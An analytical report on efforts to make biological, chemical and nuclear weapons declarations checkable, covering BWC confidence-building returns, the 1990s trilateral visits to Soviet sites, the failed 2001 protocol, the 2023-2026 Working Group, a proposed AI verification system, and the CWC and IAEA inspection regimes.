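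Outside evidence is most revealing when compared with declarations about past weapons programmes. *BWC 2006* (Isla and Hunger, 2006) found that these declarations often lacked critical detail and were sometimes inconsistent with open sources. South Africa, for example, ran a chemical and biological warfare programme called Project Coast from 1981 to 1995. Its Truth and Reconciliation Commission examined the programme in public, and a 300-page report that a UN research institute helped to publish in 2002 showed that the biological work had been partly offensive, but South Africa still did not declare it. ISS's *Biological Weapons Convention* (2014) says that the lack of any open acknowledgement of this omission casts doubt on how the form builds confidence at all.

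The Soviet Union's 1987 return listed five laboratories, roughly 10% to 13% of the 40 to 50 facilities that Leitenberg counts. This comparison overstates the concealment, because some of the others were production plants or agricultural institutes that the first forms did not cover. Even so, a return could list five laboratories correctly and leave out dozens of sites that a worried neighbour would have wanted to know about.

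### What the people who use them think

The fullest evidence on how governments treat the returns comes from Shearer and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence building measures*. Between May 2023 and January 2024 they interviewed 53 people from 24 countries, 38 from delegations to the Convention and 15 independent experts. They sorted the answers into 73 themes and looked for the themes that came up most often or on which diplomats and independent experts differed.

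Most interviewees thought that the returns contributed something to transparency, but they were much less sure that the returns were accurate. Many worried about false or missing information, and some said that states were unlikely to report anything incriminating, or anything that others could not already find out. Even rich governments read selectively, looking at neighbours, at states they already suspect, or at a single form, and then combine what they find with other evidence. Only a few delegations had ever contacted another government to clarify its return.

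Some of the content has also lost its value. In 1987 a foreign government could learn something new from a list of publications or an outbreak report, but anyone can now find most of this online, and much sooner. Several interviewees would rather have descriptions of research programmes, including those in ordinary laboratories. One was interested in the information covered by Russia's proposal to report military biological work abroad, but could not take the proposal seriously because of its apparent motive. Others feared that the proposal would make ordinary health aid look sinister.

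Shearer and colleagues conclude that the returns have not made a meaningful difference to confidence in compliance. That is harsher than what most of their interviewees told them, and the interviews alone can't establish it, because they recorded opinions about the returns without measuring whether anyone's assessment of another state had changed. The sample also leans towards people who care about the returns. The team invited more than 160 people and offices in 87 countries, but about half of the invitations to delegations went unanswered, and 17 of the 23 delegation interviews were with states that file regularly. Officials who ignore the returns may well think less of them. On the other hand, an intelligence analyst who had found a return useful would be unlikely to tell researchers at an American university.

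### The case for the returns

Defenders of the exchange value the record that forms build up over many years, and do not claim that a form can catch a determined liar. SIPRI's *Increasing transparency in biodefence* says that complete, accurate and annual returns let others establish a national pattern of normal activity, which helps significantly in judging compliance. If a state has listed the same three biodefence sites for fifteen years, a fourth that turns up on a satellite image calls for an explanation. The argument is sound, but it depends on returns meeting all three conditions, and many states' returns do not.

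A false return may also become a liability later, because it commits a government to a dated statement. When Russia described the Soviet programme in 1992, American officials could compare its account with the one from 1988 and complain about what was missing. But Russia suffered only some diplomatic embarrassment, kept its secrets and later withdrew much of the admission. A past lie can even make the truth harder to tell, since some Soviet officials could argue that disclosure would mean admitting to years of violation. In the earlier calculation about lying, the returns made exposure slightly more damaging but, unlike defectors, did little to make it more likely.

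The returns probably work best between governments that report honestly but might drift into prohibited work. Lentzos (2011), in *Submit and ... forget*, thinks the more likely danger today is that expanding civil biodefence programmes will interpret the Convention creatively, and that transparency about them can guard against this. An official who has to describe a project to 188 other governments must at least consider how it will look to them. The American projects of 2001 might have benefited from this, but they also show how easily an agency can avoid it by leaving a project out of the return.

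Shearer's interviewees thought that others overlooked the domestic benefit of compiling a return, which can also reveal gaps in a country's own rules. For a country with a growing biotechnology industry and a small staff, compiling one may be worth the effort even if nobody abroad reads it. But the people who compile the return must be able to question the people who run the laboratories. In Moscow in 1990, a deputy foreign minister was given an answer that the weapons-makers had written, and he knew it was false.

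## What has been tried to make biological declarations checkable?

Britain and the United States could challenge Moscow's false reply of 1990 because the defector Vladimir Pasechnik had told them which buildings to look at. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev, who invited their specialists to visit institutes of Biopreparat, the nominally civilian arm of the weapons programme. Since then, states have looked for ways to support their biological declarations with evidence.

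### The trilateral visits

The governments first had to agree on the length of the visits, the size of the team, the vaccinations it needed and the boundaries of each site. These negotiations gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories. In January 1991 a joint American and British team visited four institutes that Pasechnik had known well. At Obolensk the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the team out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing aerosols, the airborne mists that a biological weapon would release. At Koltsovo technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's former institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that their enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

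Moscow wanted return visits, and in December 1991 a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of them military. The team saw derelict weapons-filling lines and decaying storage bunkers at Pine Bluff in Arkansas, left over from the programme that Nixon had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve. Ken Alibek of Biopreparat, who was on the team, later defected too and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the Western visitors.

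The three governments agreed on firmer terms for the visits in September 1992. Russia agreed to open any non-military biological site at any time, as long as visitors respected commercial secrets. Visits would take place in batches of four, on 24 hours' notice, and the visiting side would give the host a written statement of its concerns. Six working groups were to handle tasks ranging from scientific exchanges to the conversion of old weapons plants, but only the visits to non-military sites took place.

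In October 1993 and January 1994 the Western team visited Pokrov, Berdsk, Omutninsk and, for a second time, Obolensk. At the first three it found aerosol test chambers, large-scale production lines in hardened buildings, space for weapons-filling lines, and safety systems far stricter than the current work required. This equipment made little sense for the stated purpose, though none of it was a weapon. That mismatch is the kind of evidence the general purpose criterion calls for. David Kelly, a British microbiologist and the only person to take part in every visit, judged that the visits confirmed Western intelligence about Soviet violations after 1975 without producing a "smoking gun".

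The limit of four sites soon caused trouble. Berdsk and Omutninsk shared their grounds with other organisations that worried the visiting team. The Russians treated neighbouring buildings outside a site's legal boundary as separate sites, and would open one only if the team gave up another site on its list.

The Russians visited three American sites in February 1994 and a British one in March. At a Pfizer plant in Vigo, Indiana, they saw the remains of American preparations to grow anthrax in bulk and fill weapons with it, but these clearly dated from the 1940s. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and admitted them there and to its plant in Groton, Connecticut, only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Kelly thought the visits probably hadn't harmed the company, but the episode alarmed the whole American drug industry.

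The British visit went much better. Russia suspected Evans Medical in Liverpool of making anthrax. The firm had in fact packaged anthrax vaccine made elsewhere for British troops in the 1991 Gulf War. With government advisers at hand, it gave the Russians the access they asked for. The British side, at least, was satisfied that the firm had shown it had never done banned work. This was an easy case, but it shows that an innocent site can give a suspicious rival access without much harm.

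The process broke down because Russia would not open its military laboratories. New rules drafted in 1994 limited visits to two days and further narrowed the definition of a site. The Americans and British gave confidential accounts of their past programmes, but the account Russia gave that October fell far short of what they had expected. The process ended after the Russian foreign minister wrote to the American secretary of state in April 1996 and got no reply.

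Reciprocity did much to undermine the visits. Britain and the United States wanted to investigate one country's violation, but Moscow treated the visits as an exchange between equals and answered each Western concern with one of its own. Equal numbers of visits also made little sense because Russia had far more suspect sites. Yet Kelly acknowledged that reciprocity kept the process going, since Russian directors might not have admitted foreigners to secret institutes without it.

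The visits also depended on spies and defectors. Russia had given no honest account of its sites, so the teams compared what they saw with what Pasechnik and Alibek had told them. Without their accounts, the salt-grinding story would have been hard to challenge. Access was easier where the new governments of former Soviet republics cooperated. SIPRI records that in October 2001 the United States agreed to spend up to $6 million helping Uzbekistan dismantle former Soviet weapons facilities and destroy any pathogens left on an island in the Aral Sea.

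### What government experts thought could work

While the visits were going on, the parties asked whether anyone could verify every party's compliance with the Convention. The 1991 Review Conference set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study the question from a scientific and technical point of view. The group met four times in 1992 and 1993 and assessed 21 possible measures.

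Some of the measures would have worked from a distance, such as declarations, satellite images, and monitoring of scientific publications and of trade in equipment. Others would have required people on site to interview staff, examine equipment, audit records, take samples or give medical examinations. The most intrusive would have stationed instruments or inspectors at a site permanently. For each measure, the experts asked how well it could distinguish banned work from permitted work, what it would cost, and how it might affect research and commercial secrets.

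They concluded that no single measure would be enough but that combinations could be useful. Satellite images can reveal an undeclared building but not what is grown inside. A sample from a fermenter may prove that it held anthrax, but a vaccine plant may have a good reason to grow anthrax. If the plant's records also show that it grew a thousand times more than its vaccine needed, the innocent explanation becomes much harder to believe.

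According to the United Nations record, the European Union told a special conference in 1994 that VEREX's results were an excellent foundation for a verification protocol, but noted that the experts had not dealt with alleged use of biological weapons. The EU also asked how far binding rules would need lists of dangerous agents. The Convention has no such list, but governments can only declare "work with dangerous microbes" consistently if they all know which microbes count.

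A United Nations paper from the same conference records general support for a legally binding instrument that would protect commercial secrets and avoid hampering peaceful biology. The parties set up the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate it. Progress was slow, and in March 1997 the group had another 38 working papers before it and was still discussing how to structure the instrument (BWC Ad Hoc Group, 1997).

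### The protocol and why Washington rejected it

By spring 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, had put together a complete compromise text that would have created an international organisation with its own inspectors.

| Measure | What would have happened | What it could have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | States would have had to report biodefence programmes, certain high-security laboratories, vaccine plants and some work with listed microbes | A baseline that no party could decline to give |
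| Transparency visits | Inspectors would have visited declared sites picked at random, with about two weeks' notice | Whether a site fitted its description |
| Clarification | A state could have asked about a doubtful or missing entry, and the other could have offered a visit | Whether an apparent omission had an innocent explanation |
| Investigations | After an accusation, and with enough support in the organisation's council, inspectors would have gone to a suspect facility or the scene of an alleged attack | Whether the evidence fitted the accusation, even at an undeclared site |

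The random visits could have tested whether declarations were correct, but checking whether they were complete would have depended mostly on the investigations. To use those, somebody would first have needed to know where to look.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that his government could not support the text, even with changes. He argued that it would do little to catch a determined violator, because equipment for banned work looks like equipment for permitted work and a violator could use an undeclared site. He also argued that visits and declarations could expose American biodefence work and drug companies' secrets. Washington also feared that other states would use the agreement to challenge export controls on biological equipment.

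The first argument was the strongest, and the trilateral visits support it. At Obolensk, officials had kept a team with good intelligence out of the most important rooms. Kelly favoured better verification, but even after the protocol had failed, he doubted that any existing procedure could establish whether Russia had permanently given up biological weapons. Supporters of the protocol, however, wanted it to make cheating riskier and more expensive, and had never claimed that it would catch every cheat. They compared it with the existing exchange of forms, which involved no checks. They also pointed out that American negotiators had spent years asking for fewer declarations and gentler visits, and so were partly responsible for the text's weakness.

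The danger to business secrets looks overstated. The text let hosts manage access, chemical companies had been subject to international inspections since 1997, and Evans Medical had coped with Russian visitors. Kelly nevertheless thought that the drug industry's reaction to the Pfizer visits had contributed to the American decision. Those two short visits in 1994 may therefore have shaped American policy more than the evidence the Western teams brought back from Russia.

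The concern about biodefence was more serious, but acting on it also shielded from scrutiny the kind of project that most needed explaining. Six weeks after Mahley spoke, journalists revealed the secret American work on a germ bomblet and a small production plant.

The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, and the other governments chose not to continue without the United States. In January 2002 John Bolton, a senior State Department official, promised to "flatly oppose flawed diplomatic arrangements" presented as strengthening the ban. The United States preferred national criminal laws, extradition agreements and voluntary procedures for clarifying doubts. These could help against terrorists, but would not have given anyone the right to enter a suspect laboratory. Later that year the parties settled for annual meetings that did not take up the protocol.

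### Visits by invitation

In BWPP's *Civil society preparations for the 7th BWC Review Conference 2011* (2011), VERTIC, a London institute that specialises in verification, called verification a missing component of the ban. That year France proposed a more modest measure called peer review, in which a state would invite experts from other countries to examine how it carried out the Convention and to discuss what they found. France held the first peer review in Paris in December 2013.

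Several similar exercises followed. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg reviewed one another's arrangements in 2015. Germany opened a military laboratory, the Bundeswehr Institute of Microbiology in Munich, to foreign experts in 2016, and Morocco hosted a review in 2017. Some exercises dealt mainly with laws, licences and safety rules. The German one let visitors walk through a biodefence site and question its staff, which is closer to what a state would want if it doubted another's declarations.

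The hardest test came in November 2018 at the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Tbilisi, Georgia, built with American money, which Russia had accused of secret weapons work. Georgia invited experts from a range of countries, who toured the site, read documents and interviewed staff. They reported that the centre was notably open about its activities and that they saw nothing inconsistent with its peaceful purpose. Russia declined its invitation and repeated the accusations afterwards.

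The visit probably helped reassure undecided governments, but it could not reassure the government that had made the accusation, which stayed away. In Liverpool in 1994, the suspicious government did at least come to inspect the site, though nobody can force it to say it is satisfied.

These visits are better evidence than a form because staff have to answer questions they may not have prepared for, and a scientist can often tell whether a colleague's account of an experiment makes sense. But the host chooses the site, the date and usually the guests. A state with a secret weapons programme could show visitors a legitimate laboratory and hide the one doing weapons work, or not volunteer at all. Very few states have volunteered, so a refusal is almost no evidence of a state's intentions. Hosts may learn the most from the visits, since outsiders notice gaps in safety rules that local officials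 no longer see.

Iran, other members of the Non-Aligned Movement, and Russia have argued that friendly visits make states look compliant without verifying that they are, and reduce pressure on states that oppose a binding system. In August 2025 delegations split over whether even to mention such measures in a draft decision, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency plus taking stock* (2025). The objection has some force, because a government that dislikes inspections can point to a peer review as its contribution. But the talks on a binding system had collapsed ten years before France made its proposal, so the visits probably did not distract states from negotiating one.

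### The Working Group of 2023 to 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the Ninth Review Conference created a Working Group to strengthen the Convention. The conference's president, Leonardo Bencini of Italy, said that no issue would be excluded, including compliance and verification, "the issue at the heart of the previous deadlock" (quoted in Dando and Whitby 2024). The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists seven subjects, including compliance and verification, scientific advice, help for poorer countries, and the Convention's institutions and finances. The Netherlands' *BTWC Working Group* credits the group with reviving a discussion that had stalled for two decades, and quotes an observer who summarised the choice as "how much to pay for what levels of effectiveness".

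The group had hoped to finish by the end of 2025. By the close of its December session, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report, according to CBW Events (2025). One delegation had used so much time that observers could not tell whether it was being thorough or, as CBW Events wondered, deliberately stalling.

The text was much further along by the end of the August 2026 session. CBW Events reported that, by the secretariat's calculation, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of it, either formally or in informal talks. This figure overstates the progress, because the rest included most of what the major powers disagree about. Agreement on each paragraph is also provisional, so if the report as a whole fails, no state has to stand by the parts it accepted.

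At the start of the session, delegations reopened paragraphs they had accepted in private. The Brazilian chairman, Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, adjourned early so that they could consider whether they wanted to negotiate seriously. By Friday they had provisionally agreed on the whole section on confidence-building. They had nearly completed the section on verification but had not agreed on its most important words.

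All sides accept that the 2027 Review Conference should set up another working group on compliance and verification, open to every party. They disagree about whether it should aim for legally binding measures. The chairman's draft repeated the 2022 phrase "possible legally-binding measures". On 17 August the United States offered to accept the paragraph if that phrase was removed, according to the automatic United Nations transcript. Russia wanted the paragraph to name a legally binding verification mechanism as the group's purpose, because it regards no other kind as valid. Canada suggested keeping the original phrase as a compromise.

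Russia is right that a purely voluntary system would leave out the states that cause most concern. But as CBW Events notes, voluntary measures could supplement a binding core, so wanting binding rules is no reason to reject them. Russia also risks little by demanding a treaty that the United States opposes. It kept military laboratories closed throughout the trilateral process, so other states have reason to wonder how it would behave if the United States agreed to the treaty.

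**Scope.** In February 2026 the United States proposed that the new group concentrate on Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy or convert any they have. CBW Events reported that many others wanted a broader scope. Some wanted to include Article X, under which states promise to share biological equipment and knowledge for peaceful ends, so that verification would also look at whether rich countries refuse exports unfairly. Others pointed out that further articles contain prohibitions, such as the Convention's ban on helping anyone else to acquire biological weapons.

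The American proposal suits a system meant to find weapons, because evidence about fermenters has little in common with evidence about refused export licences. But states that fear no biological attack may see little reason to accept inspections unless they get something in return. In August a Dutch diplomat proposed a compromise based on the wording of Article I, and delegates provisionally accepted almost all the topics listed for possible discussion by the group.

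States disagreed in the section on confidence-building over Russia's proposed form on military biological work abroad. On the first day, Russia offered to drop a paragraph on particular proposals, including its own, if a sentence on voluntary "transparency exercises" was also removed. France wanted to keep the sentence, which it said had wide support and complemented the existing forms. Australia, the United States and others also wanted states only to "consider developing" new forms, without committing to any.

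A Peruvian diplomat found wording that balanced the two kinds of proposal. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study it, and on 21 August the group accepted a revised version. The draft debated that week left new forms for later discussion, with decisions possible at the Review Conference due in 2032. Russia's proposal for a form covering military laboratories abroad therefore remained open, but its adoption could still be six years away.

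The dispute over the laboratories in Ukraine showed that the form has merit. It would be more persuasive if it applied equally to every kind of military work abroad and if Russia also disclosed more about its closed sites at home.

The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, The Brussels Times reported, and was due to end on 11 December. Delegates had not yet agreed on legal force, or on two questions the chairman had set aside: when the Convention's new bodies must decide by consensus, and how much the parties' annual meeting may decide. Bencini had warned in August that without an agreement the whole process "risks imploding", according to the United Nations transcript. CBW Events reported that individual delegates wondered whether a different forum might work better. Richard Guthrie, who writes its reports, thought the Geneva Protocol was an obvious choice because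 investigations of alleged use would fall within its remit, although it does not ban possession.

Even complete success in December would not start inspections. The Review Conference would still have to adopt the report in 2027, and the new group would then start discussing which measures to recommend. The parties would be roughly where they were in 1994, when VEREX had finished its work and the Ad Hoc Group was about to begin.

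### Could an AI system do the checking?

On 23 September 2025 President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. He did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen if it found a possible violation.

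The announcement was a notable change of tone from the country that had ended the protocol talks, but the negotiations do not yet reflect it. CBW Events' daily reports from the August 2026 session describe American objections to legally binding measures and to outside donors for a cooperation fund, but no American design for an AI system. If states have no obligation to supply data, those with something to hide can decline, and the system will have the most data on the countries that cause the least concern.

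A language model could already do part of the work by translating the returns on the parties' portal, comparing each year with the last, and checking the listed laboratories against scientific papers, patents and company records. These checks might show, for example, that a state had stopped listing a site whose staff still published on anthrax. Any party could do this on its own, but the UN's support unit lacks the mandate.

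That would mostly check returns against other public material. To detect a hidden programme, the system would need evidence that the state did not produce for its declaration, such as satellite images, customs records, orders for fermenters and synthetic DNA, and genetic sequences from unusual outbreaks. The most useful data would come from inside the plants, including microbe stocks, production logs and instrument readings. Companies and armies guard this information closely, as Pfizer did. The range of relevant sites is also growing. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, argues that measures must also cover threats to agriculture and materiel.

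Weapons work is also rare, so even an accurate monitoring system can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a system watches 10,000 laboratories and plants, five of which hide weapons work. If it flags 90% of the sites that hide weapons work and 1% of those that don't, it will raise four or five true alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 23 will be right. If a second check were equally accurate and independent of the first, about 80% of the sites flagged by both would be hiding weapons work. The obvious second check is a visit, so the system would need the access that states have been refusing since the 1990s.

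A real system might do worse, because it would have very few confirmed weapons programmes to learn from and because the people running a future programme could study how the system worked. Biopreparat was practised at inventing cover stories and could have produced plausible laboratory records too.

Trump's phrase takes trust for granted. Russia and China would be unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model trained on American intelligence, and the United States would be just as unlikely to accept one based on a Russian or Chinese model. The parties could agree on a shared model, publish its methods and let each government run it on the same data, so that they could argue about evidence all of them could see. People would still have to judge what equipment was for, such as whether a milling machine was for grinding salt.

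## How were chemical and nuclear declarations made checkable?

When the talks on a biological protocol collapsed in 2001, international inspectors had been visiting chemical plants for four years and nuclear plants for about four decades. Chemistry and nuclear physics are also dual-use. A factory can sell the same solvent to an ink-maker or a mustard gas programme, and spent fuel from a power station contains plutonium that could be used in a bomb. Governments nevertheless built three systems for checking what states declare: the Chemical Weapons Convention, the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and ABACC, an inspectorate that Argentina and Brazil share.

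| | Chemical Weapons Convention | IAEA safeguards | ABACC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What states declare | Weapons, weapons plants, and factories handling certain chemicals above set amounts | All nuclear material, and the design of the plants that hold it | The same, for two countries |
| Who inspects | International staff in The Hague | International staff in Vienna | Argentines inspect Brazil and Brazilians inspect Argentina, alongside the IAEA |
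| What inspectors measure | Which chemicals are present, and whether equipment and records fit the declared product | How much uranium and plutonium is present | The same as the IAEA |
| How hosts protect secrets | Escorts, covers over equipment, limits on sample analysis | Agreed measuring points, a right to reject inspectors | Panels around Brazil's centrifuges |
| What follows a discrepancy | Questions, then loss of treaty rights or referral to the UN | Questions, then referral to the UN Security Council | Questions, then the other government may suspend the agreement |

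### Chemical lists and routine visits

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in April 1997 and applies the general purpose criterion to toxic chemicals, as the biological treaty does to microbes and toxins. The drafters added three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine what states must report and which factories the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) may routinely inspect. The ban does not depend on these lists, so it covers a new nerve agent as soon as someone invents it. The parties listed the Novichok agents only in 2020, two years after attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury.

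| Group | Example | Yearly amount that a state must declare | Yearly amount that allows routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | Sarin | More than 100 grams at a laboratory | Any declared facility |
| Schedule 2: limited industrial use | Thiodiglycol, for inks or mustard gas | More than 1 tonne for most | More than 10 tonnes for most |
| Schedule 3: large-scale industrial use | Phosgene, for plastics | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
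| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of ordinary products | More than 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | More than 200 tonnes |

The drafters chose these thresholds with armies in mind, since a military arsenal requires tonnes of agent. Terrorists need only a few kilograms, which national police are more likely to find than the OPCW is.

States report each year what their chemical plants did and what they expect the more sensitive ones to do next, as OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) sets out. Britain sent its figures for 2024 on 18 March 2025 and a separate account of its chemical defence programme on 4 April, according to the UK government's *Chemical Weapons Act Annual Report 2025*. The forecasts are useful because an inspector who finds a plant running at twice its expected output can ask why.

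Inspectors give 48 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 2 plant. They tour it, compare its purchases, production and sales with the declaration, and look for equipment that the declared product does not need. They may also take samples, mainly to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals. The OPCW keeps a library of the chemical fingerprints of relevant compounds, and inspectors can set their instruments to search only for those. This lets them check a sample for nerve agents without learning trade secrets, such as the recipe for a new paint. It is close to the ideal inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model, which reveals only whether a state is complying.

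Governments also have some say over who inspects them. Under the treaty's *General Rules of Verification*, the OPCW sends every party the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors, and each party says whether it accepts them. According to NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty, an Indian government officer accompanies the team and watches everything it does. The *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site points out that the treaty's annex on confidential information is as legally binding as its main articles.

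### The inspection nobody has asked for

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. To address undeclared ones, the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any party demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another party's territory. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. This makes an inspection much easier to obtain than if a majority had to approve it.

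*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the rules for challenge inspections. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice of the location. No citizen of the inspected state or the accusing state may serve on the inspection team. The two sides then settle the boundary of the site, and the inspected state must let the team inside it within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country.

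The host manages access inside the boundary. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It may also let inspectors pick a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering all of them. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that anything it hides is unrelated to the accusation. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

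In four and a half days, a host could move documents and small equipment off the site. The rules partly address this by requiring the host to log vehicles leaving the site, starting within 12 hours of the team's arrival, but people and their private cars can leave without a search. Removing every trace of nerve agent from a production line would be harder, so the procedure is better suited to finding a factory than a research project.

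No state has requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and an inspection that found nothing would help a government the accuser still suspected. The accused state might retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. After the Salisbury attack, Britain asked the OPCW to test samples collected in Britain and did not demand an inspection in Russia. The possibility of a challenge may have deterred some violators, but each year without one makes a first request look more extraordinary.

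### Syria's missing weapons

Syria joined the Convention in September 2013, weeks after rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and 27 production facilities. The OPCW verified the destruction of all 27 facilities and reports that all the declared chemicals removed from the country in 2014 were also destroyed. Most of what Syria declared did exist, so much of the declaration passed the test of correctness.

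OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reported in May that, after 12 years of gaps and inconsistencies, Syria's chemical weapons declaration still could not be considered "accurate and complete". Inspectors had raised 26 issues since 2014 and resolved only seven. According to the United Nations, the open issues included undeclared research and unknown quantities of weapons. Syria had declared 26 locations, and the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme.

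In July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare what was missing. Syria did not, and in April 2021 the parties suspended several of its rights, including its vote. The penalty was light for a government that was still hiding nerve-agent bombs.

Assad fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors visit suspect sites, interview former weapons scientists and copy documents. In May 2026 the inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets. The United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons* records that some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta. Evidence could vanish even with a willing government. That January, Syria had opened an investigation into how 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo.

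Syria amended its declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. It regained its rights in July. In August inspectors confirmed that the stocks matched the new declaration and watched 42 bombs being destroyed, according to the UN disarmament chief's briefing to the Security Council in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). In November the OPCW's new head reported "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

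Russia told the Security Council that the OPCW had dragged out the case for a decade for political reasons, but the bombs make that hard to believe. Still, the inspectors' success was only partial. For years they could tell other governments that Syria's list was unreliable, but they could not find the weapons until the regime had gone. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reports that the IAEA found Assad's government had also failed to report nuclear material.

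### How to count plutonium

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty requires every party without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Panda describes their core purpose as detecting the diversion of significant quantities that a state could turn into weapons, and doing so in time. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is roughly enough for a first bomb after allowing for waste. "In time" means within about a month for material that is nearly ready for use in a weapon, and within a year for ordinary reactor fuel.

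The method resembles a shop's stocktake:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − measured closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg and ships 40 kg. Its books should show 110 kg. If inspectors measure 109.5 kg, half a kilogram is unaccounted for. Someone may have stolen it, it may be stuck in the pipes, or the scales may be slightly off.

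Measurement error is a serious problem at large plants. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with a standard error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg. That is ten "significant quantities" of 8 kg, each roughly enough for one bomb. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss must be about 3.3 times the uncertainty, or some 260 kg. Balancing the plutonium accounts every month reduces the detectable loss to about 22 kg, which is still nearly three significant quantities.

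Inspectors seal containers, install cameras, and check that the pipes and rooms match the design the state submitted. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes these measures as routine at declared plants. Anyone diverting material has to fool the scales, seals and cameras at the same time.

In 1992, IAEA inspectors caught a false declaration by North Korea by analysing samples from the site. North Korea had declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion, but the mix of isotopes in the samples indicated several separations, probably of more material. The IAEA asked to visit two suspected waste sites, and North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In April 1993 the IAEA's Board referred the case to the Security Council, but other states could not agree on a response strong enough to stop the programme,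 and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

### Iraq and the search for secret plants

Iraq had also joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly confirmed that its declared material was in place. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go anywhere in Iraq. IAEA teams then uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium and design a bomb. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main declared nuclear centre, in buildings close to those inspectors visited.

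The inspectors were limited more by their mandate than by carelessness. Governments had designed the system to check declared material, so inspectors had little standing to insist on seeing the building next door. The IAEA could in theory demand a special inspection of an undeclared place, but it had never done so. A trilateral team at Berdsk faced much the same problem, because its Russian hosts treated neighbouring buildings as separate sites.

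Baker recounts that Iraq's near success pushed governments to strengthen the system. In 1997 the IAEA's Board approved the model Additional Protocol, a voluntary addition to a state's existing safeguards. A state that signs must declare much more, including uranium mines, fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit these places, usually on 24 hours' notice, and swipe surfaces for particles of uranium or plutonium too small to see. The protocol also allows managed access.

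The IAEA now compares all this with satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and tips from national intelligence agencies. An analyst may notice, for example, that a country with no declared enrichment plant has been buying the special steel that centrifuges need. Baker notes that investigations of suspect sites are much more frequent under the Additional Protocol because they are politically easier to carry out.

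The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect the difference. For a state with only the older agreement, the IAEA reports that *declared* nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, which addresses whether the state's declaration is correct. For a state with the protocol, it may, after a long evaluation, report that *all* nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, which also addresses whether the declaration is complete.

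Baker finds no known major failure under the stronger system. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because some failures may have gone undiscovered and a government planning a secret bomb can decline to sign. Syria never brought the protocol into force. Still, refusing is informative when more than 140 states have accepted the protocol, unlike failing to file a biological return.

### From presidential visits to inspectors

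In the late 1970s Argentina and Brazil both had military governments, had refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and were starting secret work on enriching uranium. Their relations improved in 1979, when they settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná River, and the next year they signed a nuclear cooperation agreement. In November 1983 Argentina's president wrote to Brazil's president before announcing that Argentina could enrich uranium.

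Civilian presidents took office in Argentina that December and in Brazil in March 1985. Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney issued a joint statement on nuclear policy in November 1985 and set up a working group of diplomats and nuclear officials. In July 1987 Alfonsín took Sarney to the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, which was outside international safeguards. That September Sarney told Alfonsín about Brazil's own enrichment before making it public, and in April 1988 he showed him the navy's centrifuge site at Aramar.

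Although the presidents measured nothing on their tours, the visits required each country's nuclear establishment to admit its rival's experts to a place it had kept secret. A military intent on building a bomb would probably have resisted that access harder.

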